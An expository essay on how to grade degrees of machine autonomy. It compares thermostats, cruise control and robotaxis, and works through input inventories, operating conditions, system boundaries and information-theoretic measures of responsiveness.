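# Degrees of machine autonomy: grading a system by the inputs it responds to and the conditions it can work in

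## What it means for one machine to be more autonomous than another

Machine autonomy is a system's ability to pursue a given goal by responding to its environment without real-time human input. Real-time human input is any instruction, approval, correction or takeover that a person supplies while the system is running. Choosing the goal beforehand or pressing the start button does not count. Engineers and philosophers mostly treat autonomy as a matter of degree, but they agree much less about what makes a machine's degree of autonomy higher.

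A washing machine halfway through its cycle and a car carrying a passenger across a city with an empty driver's seat both run without a person operating them. The washing machine fills, heats, tumbles and drains in a fixed order and responds to little beyond the water in its drum, while the car has to cope with whatever turns up on the street. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, lists pedestrians, cyclists, other vehicles, construction, road signs and traffic lights among the things its driving system identifies. Waymo (2026) also describes microphones on its newest hardware that detect sirens and railroad crossings. Grading the two machines only by whether a person is operating them would rate them equally autonomous, despite this difference in what they respond to.

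A working group sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran into this problem while drawing up a common vocabulary for robotic vehicles. In *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) noted that the conventional notion of autonomy considers only human interaction. Their example was a washing machine, which needs nobody during the wash but does not earn a high grade for that alone. The framework therefore scores a machine on its independence from people, the complexity of its mission and the complexity of its surroundings.

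Current charts can still rank a washing machine above a self-driving car. *What is an intelligent system?* (Molina 2020, revised August 2026), a guide for engineers, sets out five steps according to how much the user intervenes. At the first step the system only supplies information. At the third it acts, but the user must confirm each action. At the fifth the user names the task and the system does everything else. Taken literally, this puts a washing machine at the fifth step. A Waymo car may not reach it, because in February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any one time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. If their help counts as intervention, the car drops to the fourth step, below the washing machine.

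### Two ranges

Etzioni and Etzioni (2016) define machine autonomy as a computer's ability to "follow a complex algorithm in response to environmental inputs" without real-time human input. In *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, the philosopher Paul Formosa (2021) starts from this definition and adds that the ability comes in degrees. On his account, a machine is more autonomous as it responds to a greater range of environmental inputs, and as it can act, reason and choose without real-time human input in a greater range of conditions.

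An environmental input is any event or state outside the system that it can detect, whether through a sensor, a message or a data feed. Operating conditions are the circumstances in which the system runs, such as the place, the weather or the traffic. For a self-driving car, a siren is an input, while heavy rain can be both an input and a condition, because the car's sensors register it and the car has to drive in it. Responsiveness, as distinct from speed or sensitivity, means changing behaviour with an input in the way the goal requires. In May 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some had driven into flooded roads in Texas. The cars that did so were not responsive to standing water, even if their sensors had detected it.

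On both ranges the city car is far ahead of the washing machine, which handles a few inputs in one kind of place, but the car has limits too. In November, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that Waymo had stopped its Bay Area service because of expected flooding and was still testing its cars in snow, although it had opened in Denver in September. Waymo had also suspended freeway trips in every state after California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its taxis from the state's freeways, citing incidents involving emergency vehicles and construction sites. A grader has to decide whether such a ban reflects a limit on the car's abilities or only a legal restriction.

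Formosa's account orders machines by autonomy but provides no unit for measuring it. One machine is more autonomous than another if it responds to a wider range of inputs and can work in a wider range of conditions. The account does not rank a warehouse robot that responds to many inputs inside a single building against a simple mower that responds to few but works in any garden. Sifakis (2018) accepts a similar limit in *Autonomous Systems*, where the model gives only a partial order, and only among agents that pursue identical goals.

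A machine can be highly autonomous in this sense while pursuing a goal that somebody else gave it, although some writers would keep the word for systems that set their own goals. Human autonomy, in the sense of self-rule, is a separate idea. Formosa describes it as requiring a person to act on values that are authentically their own, and as something other people ought to respect.

### What roboticists had already said

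Formosa states the account in two sentences and does not argue for it. Better support comes from roboticists, who had earlier arrived at a similar account for practical reasons. Beer, Fisk and Rogers collected their definitions in *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*. For Murphy (2000), a robot functions autonomously if it can work under all reasonable conditions without turning to an operator, and keeps pursuing its goal when the lights go out or one of its parts breaks. Thrun (2004) treated autonomy as a matter of degree. It is a robot's ability to accommodate variations in its environment, and people often measure its degree by relating how much the environment can vary to the mean time between failures and other signs of performance.

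Mean time between failures, which is running time divided by the number of failures, is an important part of Thrun's statement. A tour-guide robot in an empty museum could repeat one path all day, but visitors who cross the path force it to make detours. Suppose it fails four times in 200 hours in the empty building, a mean of 50 hours between failures, and forty times in 200 hours among crowds, a mean of 5 hours. Whether a crowded museum belongs in its range of conditions depends on how many failures its owner will accept. The range has no definite limits until somebody sets a performance threshold, the success rate or accuracy below which the system does not count as working. Molina includes such a threshold, and says that a system's degree of autonomy depends on the diversity of situations in which it performs well enough, as well as on how much a person intervenes. Molina's example is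 a vehicle that can complete its journey both on a clear highway and in a dense, unpredictable city centre.

*Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* reports that the predominant definition of autonomy among researchers who study people and robots together is still based only on how far the robot runs without continuous supervision or intervention. Writers on AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks for a user, use similar definitions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without user involvement, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) separates autonomy from capability, which is how well the agent does on benchmarks. Under these definitions, a car becomes more capable but no more autonomous when its makers teach it to handle snow.

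Separating autonomy from capability makes some sense, because a company can reduce a very capable machine's autonomy without reducing its capability by requiring a person to approve every step. But a grade based only on human input is easy to inflate. An operator can cut the number of interventions to zero by running the machine only where nothing difficult happens, which is roughly the washing machine's situation. Waymo's cars needed no more human help during the San Francisco storms than before them, because they were off the road. The number of interventions therefore means very little unless the grade also includes the range of conditions the machine can work in.

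Formosa's first range, the range of inputs a machine responds to, has the opposite weakness because by itself it does not measure how much the machine depends on human correction. A car may respond to hundreds of inputs while an attentive driver corrects it every few minutes.

### Automatic and autonomous

The labels people often use, "automatic" for a washing machine and "autonomous" for a self-driving car, convey less than they seem to. Sifakis compares five machines that run by themselves and shows what changes from the simplest to the most demanding.

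| Machine | What it responds to | How it arrives at an action |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Room temperature and the state of the heater | Switches on or off at fixed temperatures |
| Automatic train shuttle | Position and speed of its cars, state of its equipment | Fixed controller for safety, with some commands computed on the way |
| Chess robot | Positions of the pieces, extracted from still images | Chooses among strategies under fixed rules |
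| Soccer robot | Position and speed of players and ball, extracted from moving images | Plans in real time as the players move |
| Self-driving car | Vehicles, obstacles, traffic control and communication equipment, through several types of sensor | Plans in real time among a changing set of road users, under traffic rules that are hard to formalise |

Sifakis calls the thermostat automated but not autonomous, because its controller is an explicit rule for a fixed set of goals and its inputs need no interpretation. In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2015) describes a common usage that distinguishes the terms differently. In that usage, "automatic" covers simple mechanical responses (toasters, trip wires, old thermostats), "automated" covers more complex systems that follow rules, and "autonomous" covers machines that direct themselves or learn in ways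 nobody could predict from the code. A self-driving car is then automated, while a household thermostat that learns its owners' habits is autonomous. Scharre admits that the terms have no clear boundaries.

For grading, "automatic" is best treated as a loose name for the low end of the scale. Formosa's account doesn't need a border between automatic and autonomous machines. The definition from Etzioni and Etzioni requires a "complex" algorithm, but Formosa quotes no test of complexity that would set such a border. A mechanical thermostat ranks below the car whether it has a very low degree of autonomy or none, so the comparison doesn't depend on which is true.

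The table shows a problem with simply counting inputs. A shuttle that monitors the speed, position and equipment of every car in the train may take in more separate readings than the chess robot, yet almost nobody would rank it higher for that. The shuttle receives its readings as numbers, whereas the chess robot has to work out the state of the board from a picture and then decide what to do. A list of inputs therefore needs to record the response that the goal requires to each one, and a sensor reading that doesn't change the machine's behaviour should not count.

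### Degree and level

A level of autonomy is a numbered or named step on a fixed chart. The best known chart is the engineering society SAE's chart for cars, which runs from 0 to 5. In Sifakis's summary, at level 3 the car watches the road but the driver must be ready to take over on request. At level 4 the car drives itself, though only in limited areas or special circumstances, and at level 5 no human intervention is required. Moving from level 3 to 4 therefore changes what the driver must do, while moving from 4 to 5 changes the conditions the car can work in. Because the level combines these two quantities, a reader who sees only the number cannot tell which has changed.

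Charts can also be misread. Sifakis's summary gives a robotic taxi as the example of level 5, but robotaxis that keep off freeways and stop for floods fit its wording for level 4. Two level 4 services could also differ greatly in their degree of autonomy, if one covered a single suburb in dry weather and the other covered ten cities in rain. Huang and colleagues, whose project began as an attempt to define levels, concede that the gaps between consecutive levels may be unequal and partly subjective, and suggest that autonomy might be better understood as a gradual property. Scharre notes that different writers' levels rarely agree, and that a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, rejected the concept of levels altogether.

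A level can still serve as shorthand once the measurements exist. It cannot replace them.

### What there is to measure

Three quantities need measuring:

- the share of relevant environmental inputs to which the system responds as its goal requires;
- the share of relevant operating conditions in which it works at or above the performance threshold;
- the amount of real-time human input it needs while it does so, which the grader can count in interventions, the occasions on which a person supplied input that the task needed.

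The first two shares are the system's coverage. The three measurements, kept separate, form its autonomy profile. The washing machine's profile would show almost no human input and very narrow ranges. The city car's would show wide ranges with known gaps, and a small but not negligible amount of human help.

Scharre argues that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without specifying the task, and the same is true of calling one machine more autonomous than another. The grader therefore begins by writing down which system is being graded, what it is supposed to do, and how well it must do it. Next, the grader records the inputs the system responds to, then the conditions it can work in, and then the human input, because interventions can be interpreted only when the conditions are known. Only then can the grader decide whether the measurements support a ranking or a single score.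 The same steps apply to a software agent, with messages, files and tools in place of streets and weather. Someone should check the grade before anyone relies on it.

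## First step: stating what is being graded

A grader can judge how autonomous a system is only after specifying the system, its goal, its operating conditions, the real-time human input allowed, the performance threshold and the time period. If any of these changes, a machine that passed can fail without any change to its parts.

Cruise control, for example, holds a car at a speed the driver has chosen by measuring the speed and adjusting the throttle. In *Cruise control*, Murray and Åström (2019) simulate a 1,600 kg car travelling in fourth gear at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Five seconds into the run, the car meets a 4-degree hill. Its speed drops by less than 1 m/s and returns to 20 m/s after about 20 seconds.

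| Item | What the grader writes down | Cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| System | Every part, and any person, inside the boundary | Speed sensor, controller, throttle, engine and body of a 1,600 kg car, without the driver |
| Goal | What the system has to achieve or maintain | Hold 20 m/s |
| Operating conditions | The circumstances the grade covers, including how a run starts | Fourth gear, open road, no wind, already at 20 m/s, slopes up to 4 degrees |
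| Real-time human input allowed | What people may do during a run | Steering, which the goal does not cover, but no throttle, brake or gear changes |
| Performance threshold | The accuracy or success rate below which the system fails | Less than 1 m/s off, and back at 20 m/s about 20 seconds after the hill begins |
| Period | How long a run lasts, or how many runs there are | One 25-second run with one hill |

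The claim in the last column is modest. It excludes gusts, cold engines and hour-long drives because this run provides no evidence about them. But anyone can check it, unlike the claim that "this car has autonomous speed control".

### Autonomous with respect to what

In 2020 the control engineer Panos Antsaklis built this dependence into a definition in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*. A system S is autonomous with respect to a set of goals G under a set of uncertainties U if it can achieve every goal in G in the presence of every uncertainty in U, without outside intervention. The uncertainties are whatever may vary, in the system or around it, in ways that affect the goals. For cruise control, G contains one goal, a roughly constant speed, and U contains slopes, road surfaces, gusts of wind, a hot or cold engine and the age of the car. U does not include variation that has no effect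 on the goals, so for an autopilot it would include the design of the aircraft's cabin only if that changed the aircraft's weight.

Antsaklis compares "autonomous" with "optimal". Calling a design optimal is meaningless until the engineer names the criterion, such as lowest cost, and the constraints, because anything is optimal by some criterion. Uncertainties can be so large that no controller could achieve the goals, just as constraints can be so tight that no solution exists. In Murray and Åström's equations, for example, full throttle in fourth gear at 20 m/s just balances gravity, rolling resistance and drag on a slope of about 6.4 degrees. No controller can hold that speed on a steeper slope.

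Taken strictly, the definition gives a yes or a no, and one failure anywhere in U makes it a no. Antsaklis avoids this by allowing a probability in the goal, such as stability with 95% probability. Huang and colleagues also put tolerances, repeatability and safety margins into the mission's goals. The template gives the threshold its own row because two graders can agree on a goal but disagree about how well the system must meet it. The cruise control above would fail a threshold of 0.5 m/s, since its speed drops by about 0.7 m/s on the hill.

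If two systems have the same goals, the one that copes with a larger set of uncertainties has the higher degree of autonomy. Antsaklis also multiplies a measure of G by a measure of U to get a score, but the definition doesn't require this. A second version of the definition replaces the uncertainties with a list of the outside interventions the system may receive. Antsaklis treats the two versions as equivalent, assuming that the help a system needs is inversely proportional to the uncertainty it can cope with. That assumption fails for robotaxis parked during a storm, so a grader should record both the conditions and the human input.

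The rows also affect one another. Loading the car to 2,000 kg reduces the steepest slope on which it can hold 20 m/s from 6.4 degrees to about 5. If the driver changes down to third gear, the 1,600 kg car can manage about 9.6 degrees. The conditions should therefore include the weight and the gear, and the gear change is real-time human input.

The wording of the goal matters just as much. Ordinary cruise control meets the goal "hold 20 m/s" but fails "hold 20 m/s and keep a safe distance" when it comes up behind a slower lorry. The second goal calls for adaptive cruise control, which SAE's *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Operating Characteristics and User Interface* (2021) describes as following the vehicle ahead at a preset time gap. Antsaklis gives the example of a thermostat that residents adjust whenever they go out, come home or go to bed. If the goal is "keep people comfortable for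 the least energy", each adjustment is an intervention, and a smart thermostat that senses whether anyone is home has more autonomy than an ordinary one. If the goal is "hold the temperature on the dial", each adjustment sets a new goal, and neither thermostat needs intervention.

How long a run should last depends on the type of goal. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes goals that a system reaches and can then set aside, such as arriving at a destination, from goals it must respect continuously, such as never colliding with anything. Holding a speed resembles the second type. It has no natural end, so the grader has to choose how long the run lasts, and a longer run makes the goal harder. If hours are independent, a system with a 99% chance of getting through each hour without failure has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 hours.

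Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, fix the starting states, the goal states and a time limit before they measure anything. They fix the starting states because it is easy to invent a start from which any algorithm fails, such as dropping a ground robot out of an aeroplane. The time limit matters because extra time usually helps a system reach a destination. In one of their tests, a simulated robot had to cross a grid to the opposite corner, at least 32 moves away, through narrow gaps in a wall. With everything else unchanged, it succeeded in a larger share of runs with 60 moves than with 40.

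### Where the system ends

Antsaklis considers a car that has to keep its lane at a steady speed. If the system being graded includes the driver, it copes with gusts and inclines without outside help, because the driver's corrections are part of the system. If it includes only the car and its control systems, it may need outside help, and its degree of autonomy is lower, even though the car drives the same way in both cases.

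The easiest way to improve a system's grade is to move its boundary. Molina notes that developers decide where one system stops and the next begins in order to keep complexity manageable. That makes sense for building systems, but it gives a grader no reason to accept the boundary they chose. Huang and colleagues count the operator's control unit and even staffed support equipment as part of an unmanned system if the system needs them for its goals, including when the staffed parts do most of the processing. This does little harm in their framework, which scores independence from people separately. A grade without that separate score would make a robotaxi service look nearly self-sufficient, because its remote assistance staff would count as part of the system.

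Including the person also hides the effect of helping on that person's other work. Goodrich and colleagues assign a robot a higher level of autonomy if it receives navigation help from a person, because it then reaches its goal in more cases. But they also count the loss when a person guiding a robot has less attention for other work and may fail at it. If the boundary includes both the robot and the person, the grade leaves out that loss. It is safer to keep everyone who supplies real-time input outside the boundary and to count what they do.

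Whether help from other machines counts as outside help is less settled. Antsaklis treats it as outside intervention, just like help from people. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines autonomy as acting without direct external guidance, "particularly from human operators", which leaves the question open. Real-time human input covers only what people do, so if a distant server plans a robot's routes and is left outside the boundary, the robot gets credit for the server's work. The grader should therefore put every machine the task relies on inside the boundary.

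### The whole machine or one function

Scharre argues that people use the word "autonomy" for three separate things. The first is the machine's relationship to a human controller: it may stop and wait for a person, run while a person watches and can step in, or run with nobody able to intervene. The second is the machine's complexity, and the third is the type of decision it takes over. These vary independently. A thermostat in an empty house runs with nobody supervising it, but it is simple. A land mine and a toaster are both simple, and both act without a person once set, but the decisions they take over have very different consequences, so a high grade for autonomy does not show that a machine is dangerous.

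The grader first needs to know what type of decision is being graded, because that determines what the goal row should contain. A passenger still chooses where a self-driving car goes, so the car is autonomous in driving but not in choosing destinations. Some piloted military aircraft have a system that takes the controls if the pilot becomes disoriented and is about to fly into the ground. Scharre reports that guidance from several NATO countries recommends describing functions, rather than whole vehicles, as autonomous. Antsaklis makes a similar point about ordinary cars, which are not autonomous as a whole, although their cruise control, anti-lock brakes and lane keeping are. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a system may even have different levels of autonomy in different parts of the same task.

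The safest course is to grade one function at a time, and to grade a whole machine only against a goal that needs the whole machine. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, mention a robot vacuum that cleans each room alone but has to be carried by its owner from one room to the next. It needs no interventions if the goal is to clean one room, but four if the goal is to clean a five-room flat. Both grades are correct, but an advertisement that quotes the single-room grade to a buyer who wants the whole flat cleaned is misleading.

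### Preparation and real-time input

Real-time human input excludes everything people do before the run starts, such as programming, mapping, training a model or writing a prompt. Kim and colleagues reviewed 500 papers on people and robots and found 235 that stated or implied a definition of robot autonomy. Of these, 178 defined it by how little a human operator does while the robot runs, and only 18 by how little people had specified beforehand.

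Kim and colleagues describe two navigating robots. One follows a script (forward one metre, turn left, forward one metre and so on), while the other is told only to navigate to the goal. Neither needs help on the way, so both score perfectly on a count of interventions, even though a programmer worked out the first robot's whole route before it moved. The difference is real, and Kim and colleagues treat it as a separate form of autonomy. Huang and colleagues also try to capture it by including, among their measures of human independence, the portion of a mission plan that people generated in advance.

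The case against counting preparation is mainly practical. All machines owe their behaviour to earlier human work, and there is no obvious place to stop counting. Kim and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to measure what they have defined. A grader could measure the number of conditional branches in the code, the variety of environments the robot might meet, or the sophistication of its action selection, but in each case the programming would still determine what the robot does in a given situation. Hours of work are no better a measure. A company may put far more work into training a driving model than a technician puts into scripting a route, yet the trained car has much less of its route fixed in advance.

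A better test is to vary the conditions after the preparation has finished. Antsaklis observes that if there were no uncertainty, engineers could program every action ahead of time. Scripts therefore work well only when nothing varies. If someone moves a chair after the programming is done, the scripted robot runs into it and the other robot goes around it. The grader can then tell the two apart by the range of conditions each can handle, without having to measure the programmer's effort.

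The grade should still note two kinds of preparation. One is work needed for each new place. If engineers have to map a city before a car can drive there, the grade covers only the mapped cities and should be reported with the hours of mapping per city. The other is work that people repeat for every run. A prompt that names a task for a software agent only sets the goal, but a user who writes out every step of every task does much the same work as someone who instructs the agent while it runs. Counting those steps as preparation because the user wrote them a minute earlier would make the agent look independent when it is not.

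### What the system can do and what it may do

When California barred Waymo's taxis from its freeways, the cars lost permission to drive there but were still able to. Some grading schemes deliberately measure permission. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, grades software agents by the authority people give them. At the lowest level, the agent mainly carries out activities that people have defined. At successively higher levels, it forms its own tasks, breaks down goals, and interprets them. A person owns the goal at every level.

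*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) goes further and calls an agent autonomous only if nobody retains authority over its behaviour. A car whose owner sets the destination and can override the trip is therefore "delegated", however well it drives, while even a crude agent is autonomous from its first step if its builder kept no authority over it. This definition may be right for working out who is answerable for a machine, but it does not measure what the machine can cope with. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) also assigns the familiar driving levels by the roles that the design gives to the driver and the system, not by performance. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control, a level 1 feature, still has the role of driver.

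Capability and permission need separate entries, and the grade should rest on capability. If a rule keeps a machine out of some condition, there is often no recent evidence of how it would perform there, so the grader should write "untested" rather than pass or fail it. If accidents led to the ban, however, they are evidence about ability. The incidents behind California's ban should count against Waymo's cars in similar situations, although they don't show that the cars fail on freeways in general. Permission can also exceed ability, as it did for the robotaxis that drove into flooded roads in Texas, and that gap matters more for safety. A refusal is not always a failure either. In an example from Molina, a self-driving car rejects a passenger's order to ignore traffic laws, and it has not failed at its task.

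### Whether an ant and a vehicle share a level

Huang and colleagues report that their working group kept asking whether an ant and an unmanned vehicle have the same level of autonomy if both run without human input. On an absolute scale, which applies one standard to everything, both might be at the top for independence from people, and only the complexity of their missions and surroundings would separate them. On a relative scale, each is rated within its own context, so the same number may mean different things for the two.

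An absolute scale produces odd results. Huang and colleagues ask whether a ground vehicle should lose marks because it cannot fly. A large vehicle can cross wide ditches that stop a small one but cannot use narrow bridges, so it is unclear which should rank higher. They conclude that such cases seem to favour grading relative to vehicle type, environment, size or mission. They leave open how fine the categories should be, such as whether fixed-wing and helicopter drones need separate ones.

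The ant can still have a grade. Its goal might be to carry food back to the nest. Antsaklis applies the definition to living things, giving the example of a bacterium that reaches a light by itself in normal circumstances but needs help when something blocks its path. However, the grader cannot rank the ant against a vehicle with a different goal unless both could attempt the same task, such as crossing a stretch of gravel.

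Relative grading has its own weakness: somebody has to choose the category and its list of conditions. The simulated cruise control passes on every slope if the list stops at 4 degrees, but fails at 7, 8 and 9 degrees if the list goes up to 9. A maker who writes the list will probably prefer the shorter one, so the list has to appear next to the grade.

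## Measuring the range of inputs a system responds to

After defining the system, its goal and its performance threshold in writing, the grader can measure the range of inputs the system responds to. The grader makes an input inventory, a table with one row for each event that calls for a response. Each row lists the event, the channel through which it reaches the system, and the response the goal requires. The grader tests each row by changing only that input and checking whether the system's behaviour changes as required. Input coverage is the fraction of rows the system passes.

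Suppose two thermostats are installed in identical houses. Each is meant to keep its house between 19 and 21 °C whenever anyone is home, using as little energy as possible. The simple one has a thermometer, and switches the heating on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C. The smart one can also detect movement, locate its owners' phones and download a weather forecast. The results in this table are fictional.

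| Channel | Event | Required response | Simple thermostat | Smart thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | Room falls below 19 °C with someone home | Heating on | Pass | Pass |
| Thermometer | Room rises above 21 °C | Heating off | Pass | Pass |
| Motion sensor | Last person leaves | Stop heating | Fail | Pass |
| Phone location | Owners set off for home | Start heating in time | Fail | Pass |
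| Weather feed | Forecast turns colder | Start heating earlier | Fail | Fail |
| Thermometer | Sunlight warms the device but not the room | No change | Fail | Fail |
| Motion sensor | Dog crosses the empty house | No change | Pass | Fail |

The simple thermostat responds to 2 of the 5 events that need a response (40%), and the smart one responds to 4 (80%). The smart thermostat displays the forecast but never uses it, so it fails that row. The two "no change" rows need a separate count of false responses, because an alarm that goes off at every noise would catch every burglar and get a perfect score on the first count.

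### One change at a time

Each test needs two runs, one with the event and one without it, and the system has to behave correctly in both. The simple thermostat passes the run in which the owners set off for home, because it is already keeping the house at 20 °C and they return to a warm house. But it also heats the house on days when nobody is coming back, so it is not responding to the owners' return.

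The grader also has to choose fixed values for the other inputs while testing one. If the room drops below 19 °C while the house is empty, the smart thermostat correctly leaves the heating off, and a grader who forgot that the house was empty would mark that as a failure. Five yes-or-no inputs have 32 combinations, and an inventory of realistic length has far too many to try. A workable compromise is to test each row of the inventory with two or three settings of the other inputs, chosen because the goal requires something different in each.

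Logs of normal use can't replace these tests. If the owners come home at six every day and the heating always starts at half past five, the log fits both a thermostat that tracks their phones and one that runs on a timer. Bringing the phones home at three o'clock would tell the two apart.

If a system behaves differently from one run to the next, as many AI models do, the grader should first repeat the same situation unchanged. Suppose a car brakes for no reason in 2 of 20 identical runs. If it then brakes in 3 of 20 runs with a pedestrian present, it has hardly responded to the pedestrian.

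These measurements assume a grader who knows the system's goal and controls its inputs. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, objects that existing measures of autonomy all depend on such inside knowledge, which an observer who meets an unfamiliar machine in the field does not have. Pittman proposes comparing the machine's observed actions with a table of human ones. This might help someone identify an unknown drone, but it is a poor way to measure the range of inputs, because humanlike behaviour during the observation gives no evidence of how the machine would respond to events that did not occur then.

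### How finely to divide the inputs

Because coverage is the share of rows a system passes, whoever writes the rows can change it. Suppose a grader replaces the two temperature rows with twenty, one for each whole degree from 10 to 19 °C and from 21 to 30 °C. The simple thermostat now passes 20 of 23 rows, and its coverage rises from 40% to 87% without any change to the device.

The remedy is to start a new row only where the required response changes. Goodrich and colleagues describe an air conditioner's thermostat this way. The room may start at any temperature from −30 to 30 °C, but the thermostat has only two sensor states (below the set temperature, or at or above it) and two outputs (off and on). The 61 whole-degree starting temperatures therefore need only two rows. How well the thermostat works when the room starts at 30 °C is a question about its operating conditions.

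Leaving rows out of the inventory also distorts the grade. If the inventory listed only events that the simple thermostat can detect, the thermostat's coverage would be 100%. Goodrich and colleagues run into the same problem with their measure, fulfillment, which is the number of ways a machine can behave that reach the goal, divided by the total number of ways it can behave. Their thermostat scores 1, the highest possible value, although it can do almost nothing. The grader should therefore base the inventory on the goal, before looking at the machine's sensors, and use the same inventory for every machine in the comparison.

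It also helps to report the counts along with the percentage. Antsaklis contrasts a train that runs on fixed rails between airport terminals, where no passenger can cross the track, with a car that has to deal with traffic lights, pedestrians and drivers who change lanes without warning. The train might pass 6 rows out of 6 and the car 57 out of 60, so the train would have the higher percentage even though the car responds to nearly ten times as many events.

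Some machines meet a goal without responding to anything. A house with thick enough insulation stays above 19 °C through a cold night with the heating off. Antsaklis deliberately leaves the means, including sensors, out of the definition of autonomy, so this house copes with cold nights as well as one with a thermostat does. In the inventory, the required response to a cold night then becomes "no change", which moves the row to the other count. Coverage can also depend on a user's settings. Goodrich and colleagues mention a clothes dryer that adjusts its heat to the dampness of the clothes unless someone sets it to a fixed heat, so its grade should name the mode.

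### Sensors that duplicate each other

The grader should change the event and let the sensors register it as they normally would. To test a thermostat, for example, the grader should warm the room rather than one thermometer at a time. If the thermostat averages two thermometers, warming one by 4 °C raises the average by 2 °C, and the heating may not react. If it has three thermometers and ignores whichever disagrees with the others, warming one has no effect on the heating. Each thermometer then fails its test, although the thermostat responds well to the temperature of the room.

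Counting sensors is misleading for a related reason. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) describes simulated agents controlled by very small neural networks. The agents evolved over many generations to follow a path marked with turn symbols, in 50 separate runs under each of three conditions. In the easiest condition, the two symbols always meant left and right. In the other two, which had two and four symbols, the meanings changed from trial to trial, so an agent had to work them out and remember them. Of the 150 final agents, 97 completed every path.

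Many of these successful agents did not use all their sensors. Three of the sensors overlapped, since they registered whether the agent was on the path, off it or at a turn. Only 10 of the 50 successful agents used all four of their sensors in the easiest condition, compared with 21 of 31 when there were two changing symbols. With four symbols, none of the 16 successful agents used all five of their sensors. Two of those 16 ignored the turn symbols and still finished, though strategies that don't use the symbols take extra steps. An unused sensor is harmless if another one supplies the same information. The two agents that ignored the symbols fail the inventory's row for turn symbols if the goal includes a tight time limit. Otherwise, that row doesn't belong in the inventory.

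### Measuring responsiveness in bits

Researchers who study artificial agents often measure responsiveness with a single number, the mutual information between what an agent senses and what it does. The number rests on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a system takes action *a* with probability p(a), the entropy of its actions is

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and a coin that always lands heads has none. The mutual information between the situation S and the action A is

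I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

where H(A | S) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the situation is known.

Suppose a thermostat switches at exactly 20 °C and has the heating on half the time. If the temperature is unknown, its action is as uncertain as a coin toss, so H(A) is 1 bit. The temperature fully determines the action, so H(A | S) is 0 and the thermostat carries 1 bit. A controller that sorts eight equally likely situations into four settings, two situations to each, has an H(A) of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The situation again determines the setting, so the controller carries 2 bits.

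This number depends on how often each situation occurs. In a mild spring, when the heating is on only 10% of the time, the same thermostat carries 0.47 bits. Albantakis points out that such values depend on the test environment and are not properties of the agent itself. A grader can compare machines in bits only by testing them on the same situations in the same proportions.

A worse problem is that mutual information does not measure whether the response is correct. A thermostat wired backwards, which heats a hot room and leaves a cold one alone, also carries 1 bit. A dimmer switch that copies radio static onto 256 equally likely brightness levels does nothing useful, yet it carries 8 bits, more than either controller.

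The grader can tie the number to the goal by adding the required response, R. If the situation fixes what the goal requires, the information splits into two parts:

I(S; A) = I(R; A) + I(S; A | R)

I(R; A) is the information in the action about what the goal requires, and I(S; A | R) is the action's sensitivity to differences that the goal ignores. If the dimmer's goal is to light the room according to the time of day, all 8 of its bits belong to I(S; A | R). The controller with four settings has 2 relevant bits and no irrelevant ones, provided its settings match the four responses the goal requires. If it used a different setting for each of the eight situations, it would carry 3 bits, 1 of them irrelevant.

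*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018) similarly counts only the information about the environment that a physical system, such as a living thing, needs to keep existing. A thermostat keeps existing whether or not it has information about the room's temperature, so a measure for machines has to replace survival with the goal that people have set.

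Even the relevant bits can't replace the pass-or-fail rows. The backwards thermostat always does the wrong thing, yet it has 1 relevant bit because you can work out from its action exactly what it should have done. Bits work best as a check on the inventory. A system with high coverage and many irrelevant bits is worth examining more closely. So is a system that fails rows although its actions carry plenty of relevant information, because a simple wiring or software error may be reversing its responses.

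### Responding to things that do not matter

Responding to irrelevant bits is harmful only when it interferes with the system's goal. A robot that takes a slightly different path across carpet than across tile still reaches the kitchen. The smart thermostat wastes an hour of heating when it reacts to the dog, while sunlight on the device can leave people in a room at 17 °C.

Nobody can list every irrelevant event, so the grader should choose common ones that resemble something relevant. A dog can set off a motion sensor as a person does, and sunlight on a wall can raise a thermometer's reading as a warm room does. Each extra sensor brings new lookalikes. The smart thermostat responded falsely in both of its "no change" rows, but the simple one did so in only one, because it has no motion sensor for a dog to set off.

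Reducing false responses usually reduces coverage too. Suppose the motion sensor detects 98 of 100 people and 60 of 100 dogs on its most sensitive setting, and 85 people and 10 dogs on a less sensitive one. The less sensitive setting saves energy but leaves more people without heat, particularly those who sit still. Which setting is better depends on how much it matters, given the goal, that a person is left cold compared with an hour of wasted heat. A maker can make a machine look good by quoting its coverage at one setting and its false responses at the other, so both numbers have to come from the same setting.

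### Autonomy as independence from the environment

Coverage counts a machine's responsiveness to its surroundings as autonomy. Researchers in artificial life, who build simple simulated organisms, often use the word to mean the reverse. On their view, a system whose surroundings fix everything it does has no autonomy. One component of this idea is "non-heteronomy", which *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) explains as the agent not being determined by the history of its environment. In biology, Rosslenbroich's *The theory of increasing autonomy in evolution* (2009) proposes that the major innovations of evolution made organisms more independent of their environment. In the 1990s, the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi distinguished between autonomy from the environment and autonomy from other agents. Roboticists measure something closer to the second when they count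 interventions.

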